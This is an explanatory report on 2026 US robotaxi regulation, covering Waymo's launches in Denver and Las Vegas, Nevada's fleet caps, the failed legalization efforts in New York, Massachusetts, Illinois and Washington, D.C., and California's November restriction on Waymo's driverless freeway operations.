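The Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for hire. Its *Passenger Carrier FAQs* list a class of "limited regulation" carriers, which includes luxury limousines and charter buses. Their permits cover the whole state, and the PUC does not regulate their fares. It is not clear which permit Waymo uses in Denver. If it is one of these, it would resemble the charter-party permit that Waymo holds in California, but without the additional review that the California Public Utilities Commission requires for driverless service.

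#### The attempt to require a human on board

In 2025 Colorado's legislature passed House Bill 25-1122, which would have required a person with a commercial driving licence to be present in automated commercial vehicles, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. The bill was aimed at heavy trucks and would not have required drivers in Waymo's cars. Its passage still shows that a majority of Colorado's legislators were willing to require a human in at least some automated vehicles, which makes the state's permissive position less secure than the age of its law suggests.

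#### The Denver launch

Waymo kept people at the wheel in Denver for about ten months. In July 2026 it planned to remove them within weeks, according to Metzger's *No-mo drivers* (2026). Krystal 93's *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (2026) reported that employees were riding in driverless cars by 7 August. The first invited members of the public followed on 1 September, according to Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026).

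Denver is also Waymo's first market with regular heavy snow. Service opened there in September, too early in the season to show how well the cars handle it. If the cars run reliably through the winter, weather will become a weaker explanation for Waymo's absence from states such as Utah and Michigan.

### Nevada's two approvals

Nevada, like California, requires one approval to drive and another to charge fares. The driving approval is much less demanding than California's. A company certifies to the Nevada DMV that it meets the state's requirements and submits documents about its operations, according to Hoodline (2025). The DMV then issues a certificate of compliance, which Secret Las Vegas lists as one of two approvals Waymo needed to run a commercial service.

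The second approval comes from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates limousines, tow trucks, household movers and, outside the Las Vegas area, taxis. Robotaxi companies have a separate category under state law, "autonomous vehicle network companies". Waymo applied for a permit in this category in June 2026. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), dated 16 June, gave people with a direct and substantial interest until 16 July to protest.

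The commissioners approved the application unanimously on 20 August, 65 days after the notice. At the same meeting they approved Tesla and Uber's subsidiary Aviari. The CPUC had taken about three times as long over the filing that included San Diego.

### The orders of 20 August

*Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026) describes the three orders. The orders allow paid rides only within Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, and only within the operational design domain that the authority approved. Serving the airport requires separate permission from the county.

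Before a company can start, it must:

- provide inspection documents for its vehicles;
- have the required insurance;
- file its fares with the authority;
- give the authority information about its app to review;
- give first responders an emergency contact who is available 24 hours a day.

After the commissioners' vote, staff must still verify that the company meets the conditions before they issue the permit. The company then has 120 days to begin operating, which stops it from holding a permit it does not use. Even if Waymo had received its permit on the day of the vote, it would have had until 18 December to begin.

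After launch, the company must report crashes, keep inspection and repair records, and follow rules on accessibility, discrimination and receipts. It also needs the authority's approval before it changes its operational design domain, its geofence (the digital boundary the cars must stay within) or its operating parameters.

Most of these conditions concern the business and its passengers. They resemble the CPUC's requirements more than the California DMV's, since the authority does not ask for a minimum test mileage or a safety case. Nevada, like Arizona, relies on the company to certify its own driving system.

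### Have paid rides begun in Las Vegas?

Waymo opened in Las Vegas to invited members of the public on 14 September, 25 days after the vote, with a few dozen cars. Riders are probably paying, although reports of the launch only imply this.

KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters report from the day of the launch, said Zoox "was" the only company offering paid robotaxi rides in the city, which suggests that Waymo was about to become the second. Waymo had just obtained approval for a paid service and had to file its fares before offering rides to the public.

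Public rides alone would not show that Waymo was charging fares. In California, it gave free rides in the Ojai, the vehicle it also uses in Las Vegas, while it waited for permission to charge. But it had no comparable reason to give free rides in Nevada once it had its permit.

The service was still small in October. Waymo (2026) announced airport trips on 21 October for people who already had access, within a 24-square-mile service area. It planned to add riders gradually before opening to everyone.

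### What the fleet cap controls

Waymo may run up to 1,000 cars in Clark County for the first 12 months after it receives its permit. Aviari has the same limit, and Tesla may run up to 5,000.

The California DMV decides whether a driving system poses an unreasonable risk. Its deployment permit does not limit how many cars a company can add if each one is safe enough. Nevada caps fleet size, which can matter even when each car drives well. A larger fleet takes up more road and kerb space, and a power cut or network failure can strand more cars at once. A software fault that affects the whole fleet can also cause more incidents before engineers find it.

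A cap also limits how fast one company can take business from taxis and limousines, which fits one of the authority's stated aims, fostering "sound economic conditions in motor transportation". The authority sets limits for other carriers too. Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for 20 August includes applications from a limousine company for no more than four vehicles, a moving company for two, and a ride-hailing company for no more than 100 drivers in its first two years. The robotaxi cap therefore looks more like an ordinary part of Nevada's transport licensing than a response to the risks of automation.

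The agenda shows that Waymo applied for 1,000 cars and Tesla for 5,000, and Nevada's commissioners granted both requests in full. Tesla's higher limit is therefore not evidence that the state considers Tesla safer or better prepared than Waymo.

Until the vote, Nevada had been much more cautious with Tesla. The day before, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was limited to ten cars in Las Vegas, on a restricted stretch of the Strip and at no more than 45 miles per hour. Fortune suggested that the authority was using Zoox's gradual growth as a template for new permits. Raising Tesla's limit from 10 to 5,000 in one step does not fit that template well.

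Waymo's cap of 1,000 cars is unlikely to restrict it soon. That is about a quarter of the cars it had nationwide in October and more than the 900 it had in Los Angeles in September. In its current service area of 24 square miles, 1,000 cars would amount to about 42 per square mile, compared with 7.5 in Los Angeles. At the Los Angeles density, Waymo could serve about 133 square miles of Clark County before reaching the cap.

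The caps also do little to limit the total number of robotaxis in Las Vegas. The three orders together allow 7,000 cars, not counting Zoox's, which is well above Waymo's national fleet of about 4,000. A regulator worried about congestion would need a combined limit for all companies, or a way to lower each company's limit when another enters the market.

The cap would be more useful if the authority reviewed it as the fleets grew. The state's announcement gives no number for the second year, so it is unclear whether a company would then need a new limit or could grow freely. Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the authority's parent department, said he supported adjusting the rules where appropriate as the companies expanded. San Francisco had asked the CPUC for this kind of step-by-step control, and a proposal in Washington, D.C. also includes a fleet cap.

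For now, the requirement that Waymo get approval for a larger territory is probably the stronger control. Waymo already wants to serve more of the Las Vegas region, and the authority can refuse a boundary change or attach conditions to it.

### How the three states compare

| | Tennessee | Colorado | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check of the driving system | None | None if the car can obey traffic law | Self-certification to the DMV |
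| Special permit for a robotaxi service | None | None, but the PUC regulates passenger carriers | Network company permit |
| Where Waymo may operate | Waymo decides | Waymo decides | Approved area within Clark County |
| Fleet limit | None | None | 1,000 cars in the first 12 months |
| First public riders | By 1 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 |

Nevada has the strictest terms of the three, but they do not seem to have delayed Waymo much. Waymo announced driverless employee rides for both Denver and Las Vegas on 8 July, and it opened to the public in Las Vegas only 13 days after Denver. According to Hoodline, Waymo had planned as early as November 2025 to open in Las Vegas the following summer, and it roughly kept to that schedule.

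The permit could still affect Waymo more as the service grows. Nashville's service area expanded by a third in four months without a state decision. An expansion of that size in Las Vegas would need the authority's approval if it went beyond the approved boundary, and how long those later reviews will take is still unknown.

### The footprint in late 2026

By mid-November 2026 Waymo was carrying members of the public in 15 metropolitan areas in eight states.

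| State | Areas in March 2026 | Added by mid-November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | None | 4 |
| California | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles | San Diego | 3 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando | Tampa | 3 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | None | 1 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | None | 1 |
| Tennessee | None | Nashville | 1 |
| Colorado | None | Denver | 1 |
| Nevada | None | Las Vegas | 1 |

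In late October, Waymo also announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across existing markets in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area.

Published counts of Waymo's operating areas for the autumn differ. In July, Quartz (2026) listed 11, the ten from March plus Nashville. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number to 14 at the start of September, and *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (Loupia, 2026) then counted Las Vegas as the fifteenth. But on 17 November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave the number as 13.

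The lower figure of 13 most likely leaves out Denver and Las Vegas, where Waymo was still admitting riders by invitation when it last described the services. San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had opened to everyone on 14 October. Leaving out the two invitation-only cities accounts for the difference from 15 if Houston, Orlando and the other older areas had all dropped their invitations by then.

This is an inference, and Waymo has not always kept to that distinction. In July it described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could ride, although Dallas and San Antonio still required an invitation. An outdated count is a less convincing explanation, because the total jumped from 11 to 14 within two days in September and was rarely 13. There is also no sign that Waymo had withdrawn from any of the 15 areas.

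## Why did New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Washington, D.C. stay closed?

In early December 2026, none of these four places had a law allowing Waymo to run a paid driverless service. Politicians in each tried to create one during the year, but every attempt failed or stalled. Unions and organized app drivers led the opposition, mainly because they feared for drivers' jobs.

| Place | Legal obstacle | Attempt to remove it in 2026 | Result |
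|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A licensed driver must be in the car | Governor's plan for pilots outside New York City | Governor withdrew it in February |
| Massachusetts | No law permits a driverless service | Clause for the governor's economic development bill | Governor's office dropped it in spring |
| Illinois | Only a licensed person may drive | Pilot bill for five counties | Stuck in a House committee since March |
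| Washington, D.C. | The law allows only testing | Bill for a service with a fleet cap | Council committee voted it down on 12 November |

### New York

New York requires a licensed driver in any automated car on its roads. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in her budget to exempt commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee to take part.

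Hochul withdrew the plan in February, before the legislature had formally considered it, citing pushback from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes the opponents as an unusual alliance of unions, road safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber backs. Uber's position is awkward because its app offers Waymo rides in Atlanta.

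Around the same time, Assembly Member Karines Reyes and State Senator Luis Sepulveda introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. It does not appear to have passed. A ban would change little in the short term, because a driverless service is already illegal, but Waymo would then need two laws changed instead of one.

In New York City itself, Waymo's permit to test with a human operator had also expired by September. Mayor Zohran Mamdani says he will consider taxi drivers' interests when he decides on rules for the technology (Sayers, 2026, *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*). Waymo's head of public policy, Justin Kintz, replied that some governments would take longer than others and that the company was "committed to earning trust".

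#### Lobbying in Albany

Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying New York's state government in the first half of 2026, the ninth-highest total in the state. Uber and Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group Uber funds, together reported $13.8 million, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). Most of that money paid for advertising supporting Hochul's plan to cut car insurance costs by limiting what crash victims can claim. The group's political committee spent almost $12 million more to support Hochul's primary campaign.

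The legislature passed most of the insurance plan but never voted on the robotaxi plan. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a watchdog, told Jefferson that Uber "spent as much as it had to spend in order to win".

The lobbying figures are weak evidence that Waymo lost because it spent too little. Uber spent its money on a different issue, against different opponents. Hochul also dropped the robotaxi plan in February, so the filings cover at least four months in which Waymo had no plan left to defend. Lobbying totals also don't measure what unions can offer or withhold, such as their members' votes.

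Waymo changed its approach in September, when it began funding a campaign called A Better Road Forward. The group describes itself as a statewide coalition of New Yorkers and plans advertising, community events and a website of testimonials. Its advisory board includes Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the New York City Council; Mark Blue of the NAACP's Buffalo branch; and Mark Schroeder, who ran the state DMV for almost a decade. Waymo confirmed to Jefferson that it gives the group money and advice, but said the group's leaders speak for themselves.

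Schroeder says part of his job will be to talk to the unions that helped defeat Hochul's plan, and he points out that all 3,000 of his DMV employees belonged to a union. That makes him a sensible choice for the job, although he has no obvious answer for drivers who expect to lose work. The campaign was probably timed to the state's next budget proposal, which is due in January 2027.

The driver requirement is a barrier because Waymo can satisfy it only by putting a person back in the car. But Hochul was ready to make an exception and dropped the plan without a vote, so politics is the larger obstacle to service in Buffalo and Albany. New York City is further from opening because even her plan would have left it closed.

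### Massachusetts

Waymo announced on 5 February 2026 that it was returning to Boston to prepare for a future service. Waymo's *Back to Boston* (2026) acknowledged that the state would first need to legalize fully autonomous vehicles. In August, Waymo's cars in Boston were still driving with a human operator.

Legislators had two competing pairs of bills to choose from. S.2393 and H.3669 would have required a human operator in every autonomous vehicle, while Waymo supported S.2379 and H.3634. Teamsters (2025) announced a rally at the State House in June 2025 for the first pair and against the second.

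Neither side won in Massachusetts. MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo* reports that in March 2026 the House sent Representative Jessica Giannino's bill, which would require a human back-up driver, to a study, a step that usually ends a bill's chances there. Giannino said the state needed much more testing and data, and that Boston's roads were unlike those where the cars already operated.

#### The clause in the governor's bill

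Waymo's best chance in Massachusetts came from Governor Maura Healey. In spring 2026 her administration considered letting companies like Waymo operate by adding a clause to the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. Her economic development secretary, Eric Paley, discussed the idea with labour leaders in April and May, and they rejected it. The bill went to the legislature without the clause, and neither chamber added one.

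The public learned that Massachusetts had abandoned its permit for driverless cars only on 30 November, when the Boston Globe reported it. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state. The sequence of events supports that explanation. Paley did not directly confirm it to the Globe, but said that hearing from labour leaders and others was essential to shaping policy. Mark Fagan, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

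The drivers' influence is recent. Massachusetts voters gave them the right to organize in November 2024, through a ballot measure unrelated to robotaxis. Without that measure, Paley might have had no drivers' union to consult.

Waymo has allies in Massachusetts. Jay Ash, a former state economic development secretary who now represents chief executives of large companies, argued in February that the state should not turn away any chance of growth (Agency Checklists (2026)). A group led by Jamey Tesler, a former state transportation secretary, urged Healey in November to put the transportation department in charge of autonomous vehicles before they become widespread, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026). Tesler's proposal would at least give the state an agency to write rules.

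#### What voters think

Three quarters of Massachusetts voters opposed driverless vehicles in a poll of 500 people in March 2026, and 68% wanted a human safety operator on board. Labor United Against Waymo, a coalition that includes the App Drivers Union and Teamsters Local 25, paid for the poll. Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher responded that more than 40,000 voters had signed a petition in favour, and that opinion "completely flips" once people can use the cars.

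The petition counts only supporters, so it does not contradict the poll. Teicher's argument about experience fits a 2025 poll, cited by Sayers, in which two thirds of San Francisco residents supported autonomous vehicles. But San Francisco may have been friendlier to the technology from the start, so comparing two places cannot show that people changed their minds.

Politics is the main obstacle in Massachusetts. The state has no elaborate ban, and a single clause in an unrelated bill would have been enough to open it to Waymo. The governor's office planned such a clause but dropped it after the unions objected.

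### Illinois

Illinois law requires anyone driving on a public road to have a valid licence, and does not clearly allow for a car with no driver. The state has not authorised robotaxis, although it forbids Chicago and other local governments to ban autonomous vehicles.

Human drivers have been mapping Chicago's streets for Waymo since February 2026. Some drive the Ojai, which the company built for winter weather, according to Shepherd (2026) in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*.

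#### The pilot bill

Representative Kam Buckner, a Chicago Democrat, introduced House Bill 4663 on 3 February. The Illinois General Assembly's *Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act* (2026) would treat the automated system as a licensed driver while it is engaged. The bill would allow pilots in Cook County, which includes Chicago; Sangamon County, which includes the state capital; and three counties near St. Louis.

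A company would need an authorization from the state transportation department. It would have to submit:

- a statement of its operational design domain, within the permitted counties;
- a certification that its cars can obey traffic law, reach a safe state after a failure and meet federal standards;
- a plan for first responders;
- proof of $1 million in insurance or other cover for each incident.

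The department would have to approve a complete application within ten days. This is close to the Texas system, with a map added. But the bill's only explicit ground for suspending a company is failure to keep its documents up to date, while Texas can at least begin proceedings over dangerous driving.

Buckner has described the plan as "a very controlled program with a certain number of cars on the road". The bill he introduced doesn't limit the number of cars, so he would need to amend it to match that description.

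The department could allow driverless cars across the state three years after the act takes effect, if the pilots have shown that the cars are safe. But the act would expire on 1 January 2029, less than three years after Buckner introduced it, so statewide service would need another law whatever the pilots showed.

Another section would protect manufacturers from lawsuits over the images and sensor data their cars collect, including claims under state laws that require a person's consent. Manufacturers could not use the data to identify anyone, and only the attorney general could enforce that rule.

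#### Opposition and delay

The House scheduled a committee hearing for 27 March, cancelled it, and returned the bill to the Rules Committee the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4663* (2026). The bill was still there when Shepherd wrote on 16 November, the day before legislators met for a three-day session.

The Illinois General Assembly does not appear to have passed the bill. On 24 November, after the session, Waymo was still running an advertisement that asked readers to help bring it to the state (Capitol Fax's *It's time to bring safer rides to Illinois* (2026)). *Where to?* (Krohe, 2026), a column published on 3 December, describes Waymo as only now testing in northern states like Illinois. The current General Assembly ends in January 2027, and supporters will then have to introduce a new bill.

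Other proposals have fared no better. Senator Michael Hastings introduced a similar pilot bill. The Teamsters called it a handout to large technology companies and announced a partnership with a coalition of transit unions to stop it (Teamsters, 2026). Representative Brad Stephens, a Republican and the mayor of Rosemont, wants a pilot around his town and O'Hare airport, according to *Waymo wants to bring self driving taxis to Illinois*.

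The opponents want different things. In *Waymo begins testing in Chicago as bill seeks to legalize autonomous vehicles* (Abou-Rizk, 2026), Ronnie Gonzalez of the machinists' union said that automation was going to happen and that labour wanted a say in it. Tim Cavanagh, president of the state's trial lawyers' association, complained that the legislation required only minimum insurance. Buckner's bill would require $1 million per incident, so Cavanagh may have had another bill in mind or consider that amount too low. A motorcyclists' group wants an oversight panel and public data.

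Several of these demands look negotiable, and Buckner said in April that he was still negotiating, so a compromise seems more plausible in Illinois than in the other two states. The law is a somewhat larger obstacle than in Massachusetts, because legislators have to settle insurance, data and local control as well as permission to operate. But the bill cannot get a committee hearing, so its first problem is political.

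### Washington, D.C.

In May 2026 Councilmember Charles Allen proposed a bill to allow commercial driverless service in the District of Columbia, not just testing. More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July. Allen presented a revised version on 10 November, and two days later the Committee on Transportation and the Environment, which he chairs, voted it down.

Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, compares the two versions in detail.

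| Term | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | The transport department could raise it | 200 cars per operator, 800 in the city; only a new law could raise it |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per car |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Deadline for reporting crashes | 8 hours | 12 hours |

Under Allen's proposal, a company with 200 cars would have paid $150,000 for its permit instead of $5 million, and an application would have been approved automatically if the department missed its deadline. In return, the city would have gained a firm cap and the power to immediately stop an operator that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

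The most unusual concession would have given rideshare drivers, and independent contractors who maintain robotaxis or their chargers, the right to organize and bargain collectively. Federal labour law generally does not give independent contractors that right. Rogers writes that no other city had tried to tie that right to robotaxis.

Allen also added deadlines for wheelchair access. Operators would have had to start adding accessible cars by January 2032, or within 18 months after the city certified that a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi had entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. Accessible cars would have had to make up 20% of each fleet by 2034.

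#### Why the compromise failed

A committee killed a bill to bring autonomous vehicles to Washington, D.C., according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) and *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026). Collins describes a debate about job losses and public safety.

Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and the presumptive next mayor, had come out against it in October. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a post on the local blog PoPville, quotes her as saying that the city faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible".

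The bill's slow timetable makes the charge of rushing hard to support. Rogers calculates that paid service would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill in 2026. The bill would first have needed funding in an approved city budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress. The transport department would then have had 225 days to open applications for commercial service. Before applying, each company would have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the city.

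A law passed in 2026 would have settled the main terms before Lewis George took office, and she may have objected to that more than to the launch date. A delay lets her shape the terms. Any new bill will probably need her support, so politics is again the first obstacle. But the legal process is a bigger obstacle in Washington than in the three states, because it would add a year or more after the politicians agree.

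### Jobs, safety, traffic and access

Opponents' main objection in all four places was the loss of jobs. Labour leaders in Massachusetts have warned that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). Illinois has around 100,000 rideshare drivers. The service workers' union SEIU estimates that each autonomous vehicle replaces about four jobs.

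The union's figure of four jobs per car is plausible only if it includes part-time work. Each Waymo car gave roughly 19 to 23 paid rides a day in March 2026. A driver completing two trips an hour would need to work 67 to 81 hours a week to match that, which is about two full-time jobs.

Even by SEIU's estimate, replacing every rideshare driver in Illinois would take 25,000 robotaxis. That is about six times Waymo's national fleet in October and more than the company plans to have nationwide by the end of 2027. The jobs would not all disappear soon, but drivers could lose income much earlier, as robotaxis take the busiest or best-paid trips.

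Waymo's weakest reply is on jobs. The company told Shepherd that it wanted to invest in "hundreds" of full-time jobs in Illinois, which is few compared with 100,000 drivers. At a Boston hearing, its regional policy head, Matt Walsh, said rideshare drivers would have opportunities in the industry. When Councillor Julia Mejia asked what their job titles would be, he declined to speculate. PJ Vogt, a podcaster who covered the Boston hearings, said in GBH's *What will it take for driverless taxis to come to Boston* (2026) that Waymo had not really engaged with job loss and that its opponents had not fully engaged with safety.

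Allen's bill set aside money for retraining, but probably not much. Waymo reported in April that its fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 1,000 miles per car. At that rate, 800 cars in Washington would have generated about $3 million a year in mileage fees. Retraining would have received a quarter of the revenue left after the city's costs, so probably less than $1 million. SEIU estimated that the cars would replace 3,200 jobs, which works out to about $300 a year per job.

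On safety, opponents point to the school buses in Austin, blocked emergency vehicles and a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Supporters cite Waymo's own data, which by October showed 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Jefferson mentions a Johns Hopkins analysis that found that safety data across the industry were limited and inconsistent.

Snow and ice are a bigger concern in these places than in Phoenix or Miami. Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli told Abou-Rizk in April that the company already served cities with annual snow and freezing temperatures. That overstated its experience, because the ten areas it then served all had mild winters. Waymo's two winters of testing in places such as Detroit and Buffalo are better evidence that its cars can handle snow and ice.

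The objection that robotaxis would add to traffic has received less attention than it deserves. The Active Transportation Alliance, which promotes walking, cycling and public transport in Chicago, thinks robotaxis could help people on the city's South and West Sides who live far from trains and buses. But it fears more congestion and wants cities to have some control over the cars. Waymo's cars in California had no rider on board for almost half their miles in the third quarter of 2026, which supports that concern. Human rideshare drivers also cruise without passengers, so the increase in traffic would depend on which trips robotaxis replaced.

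Some disabled people support robotaxis because they expect them to improve access to rides. Blind people who travel with guide dogs, and some wheelchair users, say that Uber and Lyft drivers see them and drive away, which both companies say they do not tolerate. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York told the news site Streetsblog that "robot taxis will obey the laws", unlike some human drivers. Many disabled people made the same case in Boston.

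This argument is strong for blind passengers, who can use an ordinary car if it stops for them. It is weaker for people who cannot leave their wheelchairs, because they need a robotaxi with a ramp or lift even if robotaxis never refuse them on sight. Allen's deadline depended partly on when such a robotaxi first entered commercial service anywhere in the country, which suggests that none had by November 2026.

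### Why existing law favours the opponents

Vogt told GBH that Democratic states resist robotaxis because their politicians take unions more seriously and may be more sceptical of AI. This is partly right, but Waymo operates in California and Colorado, which also have Democratic governments.

Timing explains the difference better. Colorado, Tennessee and Texas opened their roads to driverless cars in 2017, and California followed in 2018, when few people had seen one and app drivers were barely organized. In Massachusetts and Illinois, Waymo needs new legislation just after rideshare drivers won the right to unionize. Illinois passed its unionization law in spring 2026.

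Existing laws are hard for either side to change. New York's bill to ban robotaxis and the Massachusetts bill to require a human driver both stalled, even though unions were strong enough to stop legalization there. Bills to restrict driverless vehicles also failed in Arizona and Colorado, where such vehicles are already legal. Opponents in New York can keep robotaxis out by preventing a vote on legalization, but in Arizona they would have to pass a new law.

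The legal and political explanations partly overlap. Politics kept all four places closed in 2026, but the old laws determined whether supporters or opponents of robotaxis needed a majority. If New York had passed a law like Tennessee's in 2017, the same unions would now have to persuade legislators to shut down a service people were already using.

Opponents in Massachusetts are also lobbying city governments. The Labor United Against Waymo coalition has asked Boston's council to pass an ordinance on robotaxi companies, according to IMPO's *Teamsters, Labor United Against Waymo Demand Passage of Robotaxi Ordinance in Boston*. At a four-hour hearing in July 2025, Boston officials ranged from sceptical to opposed (GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025)). Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, reports that unions made similar arguments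 in Cambridge in October 2026.

### Other states where Waymo has plans

Waymo has named cities in several other states where it does not yet offer public rides. The laws in these states differ, although all of them are described here as "closed."

| State | City in Waymo's plans | Legal position | What Waymo would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Seattle | Testing only, with or without a person in the car | A law that allows commercial service |
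| Minnesota | Minneapolis | No specific law | A clear ruling or a new law |
| Maryland | Baltimore | No clear permission for paid driverless service | A clear ruling or a new law |
| Pennsylvania | Philadelphia | Driverless operation allowed with state approval | State approval and ten days' notice to the city |

Unlike the others in this group, Pennsylvania already has a legal route to a driverless service. If Philadelphia still doesn't have one, the delay comes from the approval process or Waymo's own preparations.

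Minnesota and Maryland are harder to classify. A company could try to launch in Minnesota under general traffic law, but it would risk being ordered to stop. New Jersey is not in the table because Waymo does not appear to have announced a service there.

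## What can a state do once the cars are running?

California's DMV can stop a driverless service, or one part of it, as soon as it finds an imminent hazard. In November 2026 it used that power to take Waymo's driverless cars off every freeway in the state. The other four states where Waymo carried riders in March 2026 don't appear to have an equivalent emergency power in their driverless-car laws, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides there too.

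### The work-zone incidents of May 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It was the first US company to offer fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. It had added Miami by May 2026 and Austin by November.

Waymo's cars handled lane closures poorly. On 18 May 2026, some drove into active construction zones on freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post from the next day by a passenger who said their car "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every market that month.

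In June Waymo filed a recall report with NHTSA covering 3,871 vehicles. The report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Some happened in Phoenix and others in San Francisco, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo had already recalled its driving software in December over school buses and in May over flooded roads.

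Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways at the end of July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 29 July 2026). The DMV had also restricted Waymo after the May incidents. Accounts of the November order mention this restriction but not its terms, so it is unclear how closely the DMV checked the fix before the cars returned.

### The incidents of November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026) reports that the car eventually stayed behind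 the patrol cars.

The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits on 11 November, six days after the US 101 incident. Popa notes that the public found out on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. The DMV's rules require a company to tell the owners of affected vehicles about a restriction, but this does little to inform the public when the company owns the whole fleet.

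### The DMV's legal ground

The DMV determined that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers and equipment were present, and that the restriction and corrective actions after May had not prevented this.

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the April 2026 deployment rules, the department normally gives a company 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It can also limit its action to certain road types, areas, weather or hours, reduce the number of cars, or require a person in each car.

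A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. There is no sign that Waymo asked for a hearing.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data describing how it has fixed the problem. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no deadline for deciding.

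In the current deployment application, a company certifies that its system is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations lawfully. The DMV's demand is similar, but it now wants Waymo to demonstrate that ability on freeways.

Waymo may need a while to produce the evidence. It can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, because the order covers only driverless cars. But its cars probably get through most work zones without trouble, so a few weeks of driving without errors would prove little. Waymo will probably need staged closures and simulations of past failures as well.

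### Waymo's reply and the national pause

Waymo said the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV and other officials to resume. Its statement did not mention the traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare for a service of Waymo's size, but "isolated" is a poor description of a fault that had already led to a recall and then sent three cars into the same closure.

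The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. Spokesman Chris Pappas said the company did this the same day, TechSpot reports.

The most likely reason is that the cars share their driving software, so a fault in Burlingame could also appear in Phoenix. The June recall had already covered incidents in both states. Waymo would also have had trouble defending itself if a car had hit a road worker in Arizona after California had declared the same operation an imminent hazard. NHTSA could also have ordered action nationally. Waymo has not given any of these reasons itself, but it had also paused everywhere in May.

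California's order therefore changed the service in three other states. The pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin is voluntary, though, and Waymo could end it in any of those cities without anyone's approval.

The restriction was still in force on 19 November, when *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) described the DMV's demands. The DMV does not appear to have lifted the restriction by early December and has announced no timetable.

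### The Cruise suspension of 2023

California had used its emergency power once before against a major robotaxi service. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

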